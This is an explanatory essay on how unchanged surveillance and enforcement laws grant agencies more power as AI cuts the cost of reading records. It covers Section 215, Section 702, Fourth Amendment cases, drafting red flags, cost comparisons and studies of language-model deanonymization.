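# How fixed legal authorities expand as the AI behind them improves, and how to limit them

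## Why an unchanged law can grant more power

Government agencies act under legal authorities, such as permissions to intercept messages, search a database, buy records or examine a tax return. A legislature usually writes such a permission by describing the act it allows. Often it sets no limit on how many times an official may perform the act, because when the law passed, agencies had few staff and reading was slow, which kept the number low. Artificial intelligence greatly reduces the staff time needed, so the same wording can give an agency far more power than it did when the law passed.

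A hypothetical statute lets an intelligence agency keep intercepted foreign messages for five years and search them for foreign intelligence. In the first decade, ten analysts search the database by name or phrase and read a few thousand messages a year out of many millions. The agency deletes most messages after five years without anyone having opened them. In the next decade, the agency connects a large language model to the database. Although the statute has not changed, the model reads every message as it arrives, including those from citizens who happened to write to a foreigner.

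A keyword search finds messages that contain the typed words. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note, explains that a search built on a large language model instead turns each message and each question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the closest matches. An analyst can therefore ask who is organising a protest and get back someone who never wrote the word "protest" and whose name nobody typed, an example from Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

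### Authority, capability and the practical limit

An authority is a legal permission for an official body to do something, whether from a statute, an executive order or a court order. A capability is what the body can actually do under that permission with its tools, staff and data. A practical limit comes from cost, labour, time or skill rather than from law. Silent expansion occurs when better capability increases the power an authority gives, with no change in its text.

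An agency's power in practice is limited by what the law permits or by what its staff and tools can do, whichever is less. Suppose its staff could run 5,000 searches a year. If a statute allows only 500, faster software can't increase the number of searches, though it may make each one reveal more. If the statute sets no number, staff capacity is the limit, and software that can run five million searches raises that limit a thousandfold without a vote. This can happen even if every official follows the law. The added capability can also be useful, since a model that reads citizens' letters may find a bomb plot that ten analysts would have missed.

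Legal limits can depend on practical ones. American agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. This rule is effective as long as people have to write the justifications. Just Security argues that a model could draft them in enormous numbers and the official could keep signing, so the five-year rule would still apply but agencies would delete far less. This is a prediction, and outsiders do not know how far the agencies have gone in this direction because any court analysis of the question remains classified.

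An authority is also rarely contained in a single document. A statute is a law that the legislature passes. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, which a later president can withdraw without Congress. Agency procedures are the rules an agency writes for its staff under a statute or an order. Foreign intelligence uses all three. Executive Order 12333 governs most American spying on foreigners abroad, while Section 702, a law passed in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants. Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves the procedures by which agencies choose targets, protect Americans' details and search what they have collected, but it does not approve each target.

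Because of these layers, growth in power can be "silent" to some people and not to others. A new tool can leave the statute unchanged and still require new wording in the procedures, which the public may not be able to read. The NSA and the CIA recently obtained approval for automated processing tools under Section 702, but the government blacked out so much of the description that *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* has to infer from the rest that the tools resemble a modern search engine. The FISC knew about that growth, but a voter or member of Congress who reads only the statute would not.

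### Amendment, reinterpretation and function creep

Powers also grow in ways that have little to do with better tools, and people often confuse these with silent expansion. The plainest is amendment. Congress twice reworded a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that opens federal records to the public. In 1974 it dropped "clearly" from "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", and in 1986 it replaced "would constitute" with "could reasonably be expected to constitute". Both changes made it easier for law enforcement agencies to withhold records, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), could trace each one to a dated act and a page of the congressional record. Amendment can also be gradual. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes surveillance laws that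 begin with strict safeguards, which weaken bit by bit after somebody argues that they make the power ineffective. The purpose of the power stays much the same throughout, but somebody has to make the case for each loosening.

Official reinterpretation changes the accepted meaning of a law without changing its text, and it can shrink a power as well as enlarge it. The wording of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches, has not changed since 1791, but American judges long disagreed over whether a "search" required physical trespass. *Put the Katz Back in the Bag* (2025) traces that disagreement up to *Katz v. United States*, the 1967 case in which the Supreme Court held that agents had searched a man when they recorded his calls through a device on the outside of a telephone booth, though they never entered it. The ruling reduced police power, and it did so in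 an opinion that anyone could read.

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for a new purpose. *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The AI Now Institute, a research group, gives the example of an employer that installs a system to control who enters the company's grounds and then uses it to track attendance. This can happen without any improvement in the technology. In the invented case, function creep would mean tax inspectors searching the intelligence store. If the intelligence agency still searches the store for foreign intelligence, but a thousand times more thoroughly, the purpose has not changed. A rule that confines data to its original purpose would stop the tax inspectors but would not limit the agency's use of the model for these searches.

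Real cases combine these causes. An agency that buys a model may also get its lawyers to decide that a scan by software is not a "search" until a person looks at the result. Its power then grows through both silent expansion, from the purchase, and reinterpretation, from the legal opinion. An overseer who finds only the purchase order or only the opinion will miss part of the reason for that growth.

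### Policy drift

Political scientists have studied a broader version of this effect for two decades, mostly in welfare policy. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, gave the name "drift" to changes in a policy's effect that occur without significant changes in its structure. He argued that the risks Americans faced had changed even though most social programmes had survived attempts to cut them. For instance, private employers provided health coverage to fewer low-paid workers, and the failure of health reform in the early 1990s left that gap open. Other scholars had concluded from the programmes' survival that little had happened, but counting only new laws misses the effect of a failed reform.

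Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, tightened the definition of drift to cases where the formal rules and their interpretation stay fixed while outside circumstances change the outcome. The standard example is a minimum wage that Congress does not link to inflation, because the figure in the statute stays the same but buys less each year. Galvin and Hacker distinguish drift from "conversion", in which officials reinterpret or repurpose a rule, and from "layering", in which lawmakers add a new policy on top of an old one, though they concede that drift and conversion often overlap.

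Most writing on drift concerns programmes that wither, but Galvin and Hacker also include drift that expands a policy, and class American welfare and disability insurance as examples. Silent expansion mostly fits this category. However, Hacker describes drift as happening largely outside policymakers' immediate control, like inflation or an ageing population, whereas someone in an agency chooses to buy its tools. A writer in Lawfare observes that the federal government has begun to reshape executive power through ordinary procurement and existing immigration authorities. The writer's examples include ImmigrationOS, a platform that joins government records to commercial data and helps officials decide whom to pursue. The decision to buy it was made within the agency rather than by the legislature.

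The politics of drift apply fairly well to legal powers that grow as AI improves. When a bill can be blocked at many points, those who gain from drift need to block an update at only one of them. Hacker thought much of the drift he studied was deliberate in this sense. Galvin and Hacker add that voters seldom lead the resistance, because campaigners must first persuade them that an updated law would have produced a different result. That is hard even with a minimum wage, where every worker can read the payslip. It is harder when a model reads people's messages, because they get no notice of it.

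### Where the practical limit came from

The expense and effort that once held officials back matter here because they also protected people. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that they did this in much the way that rights do. He started from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, under which a person has a right against interference when others have a duty to hold back. Law creates that duty by threatening a penalty. Prices, social norms and physical barriers also make people hold back, and they work as the penalty does, by making the act more expensive, difficult or unpleasant. Surden said that if society relies on a barrier to prevent something it would otherwise have outlawed, policymakers should treat the resulting protection as equivalent to a right.

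Some barriers to getting information are deliberate, like a fence or encryption. Surden was more interested in what he called latent structural constraints, barriers that exist only because technology has not yet removed them. One example is the personal data in court files, such as social security numbers and bank details. The files were public, but to find one fact in them, a person had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for boxes of paper and read thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did this casually, so legislatures didn't need to forbid it. Then courts put searchable documents on the web. Surden compared losing such a constraint to the repeal of a privacy law. The effect on the people involved is the same, but everyone can see what a repeal takes away.

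He also pointed out that a cost barrier stops conduct before it happens, whereas a law mostly punishes it afterwards, if anyone finds out. A legislature that replaces a lost cost barrier with a prohibition therefore gets weaker protection, unless it also funds detection and enforcement. But cost barriers block harmless and useful searches along with abusive ones, and a well-drafted law can let the useful ones through.

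The comparison with rights has limits, because legislative silence is poor evidence either way of what lawmakers intended. Surden acknowledged that one often cannot tell whether they counted on the practical difficulty of an activity to limit it or never thought about it, and he left it to policy debate whether any particular interest deserves protection. His argument also cannot settle which decade's practical difficulties the law ought to preserve. When encryption makes wiretapping harder and police ask for new powers to restore what they have lost, they too are treating an old state of technology as an entitlement. The argument does establish a more modest point that is more useful to drafters, which is that the absence of a legal limit does not show that anybody decided against having one.

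The Supreme Court had already accepted a version of the idea by then. In the Reporters Committee case, a CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal record, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family company a Pennsylvania commission had described as dominated by organised crime figures. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because arrests and convictions are public events. The government answered that rap sheets had a "practical obscurity", and the Court agreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. It also noted that a computer keeps information people would otherwise have forgotten. No justice dissented from the result, and the majority held that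 the exemption protects the rap sheets of private citizens as a class.

The case gives less protection against government than its famous phrase suggests. The Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in a disclosure statute, and it said in a footnote that the constitutional question was different. Its ruling kept the compilation from the press, but the FBI, which had made it, went on using it. In 1930 Congress had given the bureau's identification division the job of "acquiring, collecting, classifying, and preserving" crime records, and by 1989 the FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people. The Court also recalled its 1977 decision to let New York keep a central computer file of everyone who obtained certain prescription drugs, even though it recognised that such files threatened privacy.

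### The Fourth Amendment in brief

Americans look first to the Fourth Amendment for a constitutional limit on the government itself. In criminal investigations, it often requires police to get a warrant, an order that a judge signs in advance. The judge may sign only on probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the place and the things the police are after. A similar rule applies to foreign intelligence. To target someone inside the United States, the government must generally show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Both requirements check the government's reasons and also limit how many targets it can pursue, because someone has to prepare an application for each one.

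The Fourth Amendment covers only what courts count as a search or seizure, which leaves out much modern data. Under the third-party doctrine, information that a person gives to a company generally loses the amendment's protection. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Investigators then still had to read the records they obtained, which limited surveillance in practice. If AI does the reading, that limit disappears, and people have little protection wherever no statute fills the gap. Anthropic's chief executive made this point during a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, he wrote that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to obtain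 a week or more of a person's past location records from a mobile-phone company.

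## How to spot a provision that will grow

A reader can find most of these provisions by going through a statute clause by clause and supposing that the agency could read, compare and remember everything it lawfully holds without effort. If a clause would then let officials do far more than they do today, a practical limit has been holding them back, and better AI will weaken that limit. A fixed cap on searches passes this test because it would still limit officials.

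Six drafting features tend to fail this test. Several appear in Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215, which has since lapsed, let the FBI demand business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC).

### Rules for collection but not for analysis

Surveillance statutes often regulate how an agency gets information, how long it keeps it and who else may receive it. Section 215 set a test for obtaining records and told the Attorney General to adopt procedures "governing the retention and dissemination" of them. Those words don't cover what analysts may infer from the records while the agency holds them. The FISC added conditions on searching the records, but it set them in its own orders and could relax them without Congress.

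The gap widens as analysis improves, because analysts can learn more from the same records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeal over the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records, the Second Circuit noted that a call to a hotline can reveal that the caller is a rape victim or has an addiction, even if nobody listens to the call. The court also cited *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of anonymous card records for 1.1 million people. Four places and times at which a person had shopped were enough to pick out 90% of them.

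A reader can find this feature by listing the verbs the statute restricts. If the list has "acquire", "retain" and "disseminate" but not "use", "combine" or "infer", the statute lets the agency analyze information in any way its tools allow.

### Safeguards tied to a human act

Some safeguards apply only when a person does something, such as typing a name, opening a file or signing a form. Section 702 defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, which fits an analyst typing a search better than a model that reads everything unprompted. Another such safeguard is the written justification for keeping Americans' data beyond five years.

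A provision can also require approval of a process instead of each act. The FISC once required that both it and government lawyers review every automated query process proposed for the telephone records. From July 2013, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, it required these reviews only for new or modified processes. An unchanged process could then keep running without fresh review, however many searches it made.

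In *Clapper*, the government relied on the difference between human and machine reading. It argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury because they could not show that anyone had reviewed their call records. The Second Circuit held that collecting the records was enough of an injury to bring a case. It added that the government had admitted that its computers searched all the stored records each time an analyst ran a query. A drafter who wants a safeguard to cover that machine search has to say so explicitly, for example by forbidding any "person or automated process" to search a record without approval.

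### Standards such as "relevant"

Words like "relevant", "necessary" and "reasonable" describe a connection between the information and a purpose. Software can find a faint statistical link between almost any record and almost any purpose, so these words are less strict than they seem when an official has to explain the connection. Section 215 is the best-documented case of such a word ceasing to be a real limit, though the software was far simpler than a modern AI model.

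Congress created the power in 1998 to cover a few kinds of business. The FBI needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that "the person to whom the records pertain" was a foreign power or its agent. The PATRIOT Act and later amendments dropped that test and let the FBI seek "any tangible things" by showing only reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)".

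In May 2006 the FISC approved the use of this wording to collect telephone records in bulk. Every day, phone companies had to give the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The public learned of this in June 2013, when the Guardian published an order to Verizon leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Analysts started from a "seed", a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. They could retrieve the numbers in contact with the seed, then those numbers' contacts and, until 2014, a third round of contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps from one seed would reach about a million numbers.

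The government conceded that almost none of the people in the database had any link to terrorism. It argued that nobody could tell in advance which calls mattered. An analyst who learned of a suspect's number in May would want to see whom the suspect had rung in January, which was possible only if the NSA already held January's records. The government therefore considered the whole collection relevant, because the search would not work without it. The FISC agreed. It pointed out that Congress had deliberately removed the requirement of specific facts, and it relied on strict access rules to protect everyone else. By early 2015 it had renewed the programme 41 times.

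The Second Circuit rejected this reading on 7 May 2015. It accepted that relevance is a generous standard and that Congress had borrowed it from grand juries, the panels that investigate crimes and can demand documents. Courts had let grand juries make very large demands, including one for two years of money orders over $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City. But every such demand was limited by time or by the facts of an inquiry, and the Second Circuit had once narrowed a subpoena for the contents of three filing cabinets because it was too broad. The telephone orders covered everyone's calls indefinitely, including calls not yet made.

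The court based its decision more on the words around "relevant" than on "relevant" itself. A record had to be relevant to "an authorized investigation", and the government had named no specific investigation, only counterterrorism in general. Congress had also excluded threat assessments, preliminary inquiries that the FBI can open without any particular facts. The court thought Congress could hardly have meant to permit collection on an even weaker basis.

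In a footnote, the judges answered the government's claim that records become relevant when a search technique needs them, borrowing from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan watchdog within the executive branch. Under this theory, they said, the government's only limit would be its "technological capacity to ingest information and sift through it efficiently". The same argument would cover bank, medical and email records. If Congress had wanted that, the court would have expected a substantial debate and "unmistakable language".

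The programme was an official reinterpretation, and silent expansion made it attractive. A nation's call records would have been of little use to an agency that had to read them on paper. Once computers could store and search them cheaply, a broad meaning of "relevant" became worth arguing for. Amendment also helped, because the 1998 text, which required a named person and specific facts, would have been much harder to read so broadly. The case also shows that drafters can't rely much on later correction. A court rejected the reading nine years after the FISC first accepted it, and only after a leak had given the plaintiffs proof that the government held their records.

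### No cap on the number of people

The 1998 wording set no cap on the number of people covered, but it limited that number in practice by referring to "the person". The FBI needed facts about a particular person, so each additional person meant more work. "Any tangible things" has no such effect. The Second Circuit found that the telephone orders had no limits "as to subject matter or individuals covered". The lack of a cap mattered less when governments "didn't have enough ears" to monitor more than particular people and groups, as Hosein and Palow wrote in *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance* (2013).

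The best sign that a provision will not grow is a singular noun with a factual test attached. Plural or mass nouns ("records", "communications", "data") deserve a closer look, and so does an approval that covers a programme or a year rather than a person, as under Section 702. A cap can be too low in an emergency, but the legislature can allow officials to exceed it and require them to report when they do.

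### Exemptions for public and purchased data

Many privacy rules don't cover information that is already public. Section 215's handling rules restricted the spread of "nonpublicly available information" about Americans. The FBI's 2008 guidelines, as the Second Circuit described them in *Clapper*, similarly list "obtaining publicly available information" among the relatively unintrusive methods that agents may use without a supervisor's approval. That label is fair when one agent reads one newspaper article. Under the same permission, however, software can gather ten years of somebody's posts, photographs and property records into something close to a private file. The Supreme Court recognised the difference in the Reporters Committee case, but only when interpreting an exemption from disclosure.

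A different gap lets agencies buy data. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what phone and email companies may give the government, but it lets them pass customer records, though not the contents of messages, to "any person other than a governmental entity". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* explains that a broker can therefore buy data, analyse it and sell it to an agency that would otherwise have needed a court's permission. The group campaigns to close that gap, but its account fits the text of the Act. The restriction depends on who receives the data first, so it doesn't cover the broker's sale to the agency.

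### Duties and penalties that officials rarely enforced

A statute can impose a duty on millions of people while officials pursue only a few hundred. The legislature may have set a harsh penalty to deter people who were unlikely to be caught. When software can find nearly everyone who breaks the rule, officials can impose that penalty on all of them. Enforcing the rule evenly is in some ways fairer than punishing an unlucky few, but the legislature never had to consider the penalty's effects at that scale. Officials with a complete list of offenders can also still choose whom to punish.

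Immigration law has several such powers. The Secretary of State may revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". Another provision permits deportation where a person's presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has relied on those words, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Neither power has a cap. One practical limit on using them against speech was that an official had to come across it first.

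In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that AI would review student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas after its attack on Israel in October 2023. Officials would also check government databases, news reports and lawsuits. EFF, a digital-rights group, put the number of students whose accounts were under review in the tens of thousands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that later that year the authorities announced a review of more than 55 million visa holders for any violation that could lead to deportation. At ten minutes a file, that would take about 4,600 officials a full year.

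Courts and tribunals have split over these powers. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled after a trial that the policy of arresting and deporting foreign students for pro-Palestinian advocacy was unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that he also found it arbitrary, because it used immigration law in a way nobody had before. His reasons would apply equally if a clerk had found the students by hand. The government appealed and was still submitting arguments in late October 2026, according to a filing posted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers brought the case.

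Three labour unions are suing over the monitoring itself. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to monitor lawful residents' online speech for views it dislikes. EFF (2026), which represents the unions, announced that on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

Other rulings have favoured the government. According to LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026), a federal court held in August that it could not hear a challenge to visa revocations, because Congress allows courts to review them only during deportation proceedings. The plaintiffs, two Canadian investors, had alleged that officials matched visa holders against a crime database. On 4 December the Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal inside the Justice Department, ordered the deportation of Mohsen Mahdawi,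 a permanent resident who had joined campus protests. It held that deporting him for lawful speech did not violate the First Amendment. ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026) calls the foreign-policy ground for deporting him "rarely used" and reports that he has appealed. AI is not known to have identified Mahdawi, but if the ruling stands, the government could use the same ground against many people whom AI does identify.

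### A limit that erodes without AI

Inflation can also enlarge a power. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted. Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and it is probably near $80,000 now. Had the threshold kept pace with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

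In 2025 the Treasury went further in one region. It ordered money-service businesses along parts of the southwest border to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 in September (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes a renewal that ran until 2 September 2026. The national threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties pressed the Treasury to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it every five years.

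This is the same kind of policy drift that affects an unindexed minimum wage. Anyone can measure it with a published price index, and a drafter can fix it with one sentence. No comparable index exists for an agency's ability to read. The two kinds of growth can also combine. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used the Treasury's main search portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Because of inflation, the government holds a huge number of records of ordinary cash transactions, most of them unread. If an agency has AI read the rest, it will gain far more from the old $10,000 figure than it has from inflation alone.

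### An invented provision, marked up

The following clauses belong to no real statute, but each resembles ones that do.

> **Section 4. Smuggling.** (a) The Director may require an airline to provide passenger records relevant to preventing smuggling. (b) No officer may open a record about a citizen without a supervisor's written approval. (c) The Agency shall destroy each record within 180 days of receiving it. (d) Clauses (b) and (c) do not apply to information that is publicly available or offered for sale. (e) A traveller who fails to declare goods worth more than $800 is liable to a penalty of $5,000.

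| Clause | Words that hold | Words that stretch |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "an airline" and "passenger records" confine the demand to one industry and one kind of record. | "relevant to preventing smuggling" names a general aim, not an investigation, so a model that scores every journey for risk makes every passenger relevant. No words limit the number of passengers. |
| (b) | "about a citizen" identifies whom the rule protects. | "officer" and "open" leave out software that reads the records unopened. "written approval" slows officials only while people have to write it. |
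| (c) | "destroy" and "within 180 days" work the same however fast the agency reads. | "each record" may not cover a risk score that the agency worked out from the record and kept. |
| (d) | None. | "offered for sale" lets the agency buy similar records from a broker, then open them without approval and keep them for good. |
| (e) | "fails to declare" describes a definite act. | "$800" shrinks with inflation. The $5,000 penalty may have suited a time when inspectors opened one bag in a thousand, but software could compare every traveller's purchases with the declaration form. |

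The drafter should start with clause (d), because while it stands the agency can avoid any improvement to (b) or (c) by buying the data. Clause (a) could then require "specific facts about a named passenger", which would restore the work that each demand once involved, but would also stop the agency from scanning all passengers for a smuggling pattern that no officer would notice. Clause (b) could read "no officer or automated system may open, search or score a record", though naming the tool raises the dispute over whether laws should be technology-neutral. For clause (e), the drafter could index the $800 to prices, but has to reset the penalty on the assumption that inspectors will catch almost everyone.

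## How to measure how much a power has grown

To measure how far a power has grown, an overseer has to compare what an agency can do now with what it could do before its tools improved. Reading the statute clause by clause shows only where the power can grow. Cost is the easiest thing to compare, because a practical limit is often just an expense that no agency would have paid.

### The price of following a car

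In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the government carried out a search when it attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed the car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of surveillance would once have taken a large team of agents, so police rarely attempted it. Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

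Bankston and Soltani started with the cost of an FBI agent. Pay and benefits came to about $131,000 a year for 2,600 working hours, or $50 an hour. Following someone covertly takes about five agents, who cover the different routes the suspect might take and relieve one another. If each agent drives a car, running costs add $5 an hour per car, for a total of $275 an hour. With a beeper, a radio transmitter that agents hide on the suspect's car and follow from a few miles away, the team shrinks to two agents in one car. A GPS tracker takes only four hours of agents' time to install and remove, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. To track a phone, the police pay the phone company, and Bankston and Soltani used the companies' 2009 rates.

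| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

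From these figures, Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that using a new technique should count as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Over 28 days, a beeper costs a bit more than a third as much as five cars, so using one would not count as a search. This fits the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to let police track a beeper on public roads without a warrant. A GPS tracker costs about a three-hundredth as much as a beeper, so using one would count as a search.

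The rule's fit with these two cases is weak evidence for it, because Bankston and Soltani derived the rule from them and admit that the tenfold line is "somewhat arbitrary". The rule is also stricter than Alito, who accepted short-term monitoring on public streets. Even for a single day, a GPS tracker is eleven times cheaper than a beeper, which puts it over the tenfold line. The saving also depends heavily on how long the tracking lasts. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary on his website, Soltani says GPS is 28 times cheaper than a team of officers. That figure is for one day, and over 28 days GPS is 770 times cheaper.

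The prices are old, but the method still works. Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring the location data, not the cost of reviewing it. For AI, the method also needs to include the cost of review, because that is the cost AI mainly reduces.

### Reading a million people's messages

Suppose an agency lawfully holds 30 days of messages from one million people. If each person sends 30 messages a day and each message has 20 words, the agency holds 18 billion words. At 250 words a minute, people would need 1.2 million hours to read them. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost $60 million and keep about 5,500 agents busy for the whole month.

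Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the messages contain roughly 24 billion tokens. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. At that price, having the model read all the messages costs $2,400.

A fuller estimate also includes the cost of instructions, output and human review. If the agency submits each person's messages one day at a time, with 200 tokens of instructions, and gets 20 tokens back, it pays about $900 more. It may also want a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens, or Gemini 4 Argon, which Google Cloud lists at $4. If the model flags one message in a thousand and an official spends five minutes checking each, the review takes 75,000 hours and costs $3.75 million.

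| What the agency pays for | Cost | How many times more human reading costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, reading only | $2,400 | 25,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna with instructions and answers | $3,300 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reading only | $96,000 | 625 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reading only | $240,000 | 250 |
| GPT-6 Luna with instructions, answers and human checks | $3.75 million | 16 |

All of these pass the tenfold mark, though the last barely does. Once officials check the results, nearly all the money pays for their time, and the number of messages flagged matters far more than the price of the model. If Luna flagged one message in 500, human reading would cost only eight times as much, and by the tenfold rule nothing important would have changed. An agency that skips the checks keeps the full saving but acts on the model's mistakes. An overseer who hears that a tool has cut costs ten-thousandfold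 should ask who checks its output.

Real tasks can show much smaller savings. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to extract data from 278 scientific publications. This cost $324, about six times less than the estimated $2,002 for people to do it. For each publication, the model processed about 257,000 tokens and wrote 52,000, far more than skimming a text message takes. The same tokens would cost about $14 at Luna's prices, making the newer model about 140 times cheaper than people if it did the job equally well.

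Price changes can alter how much a power appears to have grown within months. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. It cut the price to $0.20 from 30 July, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, and Luna's successor costs half that. Some older small models were already cheap, so Luna's price cut overstates the general trend. But OpenAI estimated that a task costing a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier cost about six cents on Luna, as The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reported. By that estimate, an agency can cross the tenfold line in a year just by updating its model. Prices could also rise again, since AI companies sell at a considerable loss, according to *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026),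 a study that compares language models with human annotators.

Cost still limits some kinds of surveillance. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of processing footage from 100 million American cameras. At one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, it comes to about $30 billion a year. He expected that cost to fall tenfold each year, which is a guess.

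A fall in cost is also a poor measure of how much a power has grown when the law sets the limit. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives an average cost of $92,963 for installing and monitoring a criminal wiretap. The busiest state wiretap, in a Massachusetts drug case, intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days. If those messages averaged 20 words, an agent would need about 420 hours to read them, costing $21,000, while Luna could read them for less than a dollar. Police would save money, but American law would still require a judge to approve each criminal wiretap.

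### Reach and speed

An overseer can measure reach directly by counting how many people each analyst can cover. When the Supreme Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculated that following that many suspects without trackers would take 15,000 agents working without sleep, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed. In the message example, an agent can cover about 180 people by reading everything, or about 2,900 by checking only what Luna flags.

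A related measure is the share of its records that an agency examines. According to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, American banks file roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity with the Treasury each year, and officials read almost none of them. That is not an official figure. If the reports average 1,000 words, Luna could read a year's worth for about $530, so the share examined could rise from almost none to all of them without a noticeable increase in spending.

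Speed matters because late answers are often useless. One agent would need about 460 years to read the million people's messages. Even a team that finished in a month would be too slow to help police find the organisers of a protest during the protest. A model that reads messages as they arrive could help, but a cost figure would not show this difference in speed.

### What an agency can infer

A model can also discover things in old records that few human readers would have had the time or knowledge to find, such as the identity of an anonymous writer. Cost, reach and speed don't capture it, because they are measured the same way whoever does the reading. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured this ability.

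In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 of 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A language model with web search looked for each publication and rated its confidence in every match. Li checked the seven interviews with top ratings and confirmed six matches. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the matches were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author.

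In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose names they could verify because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers point out that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most.

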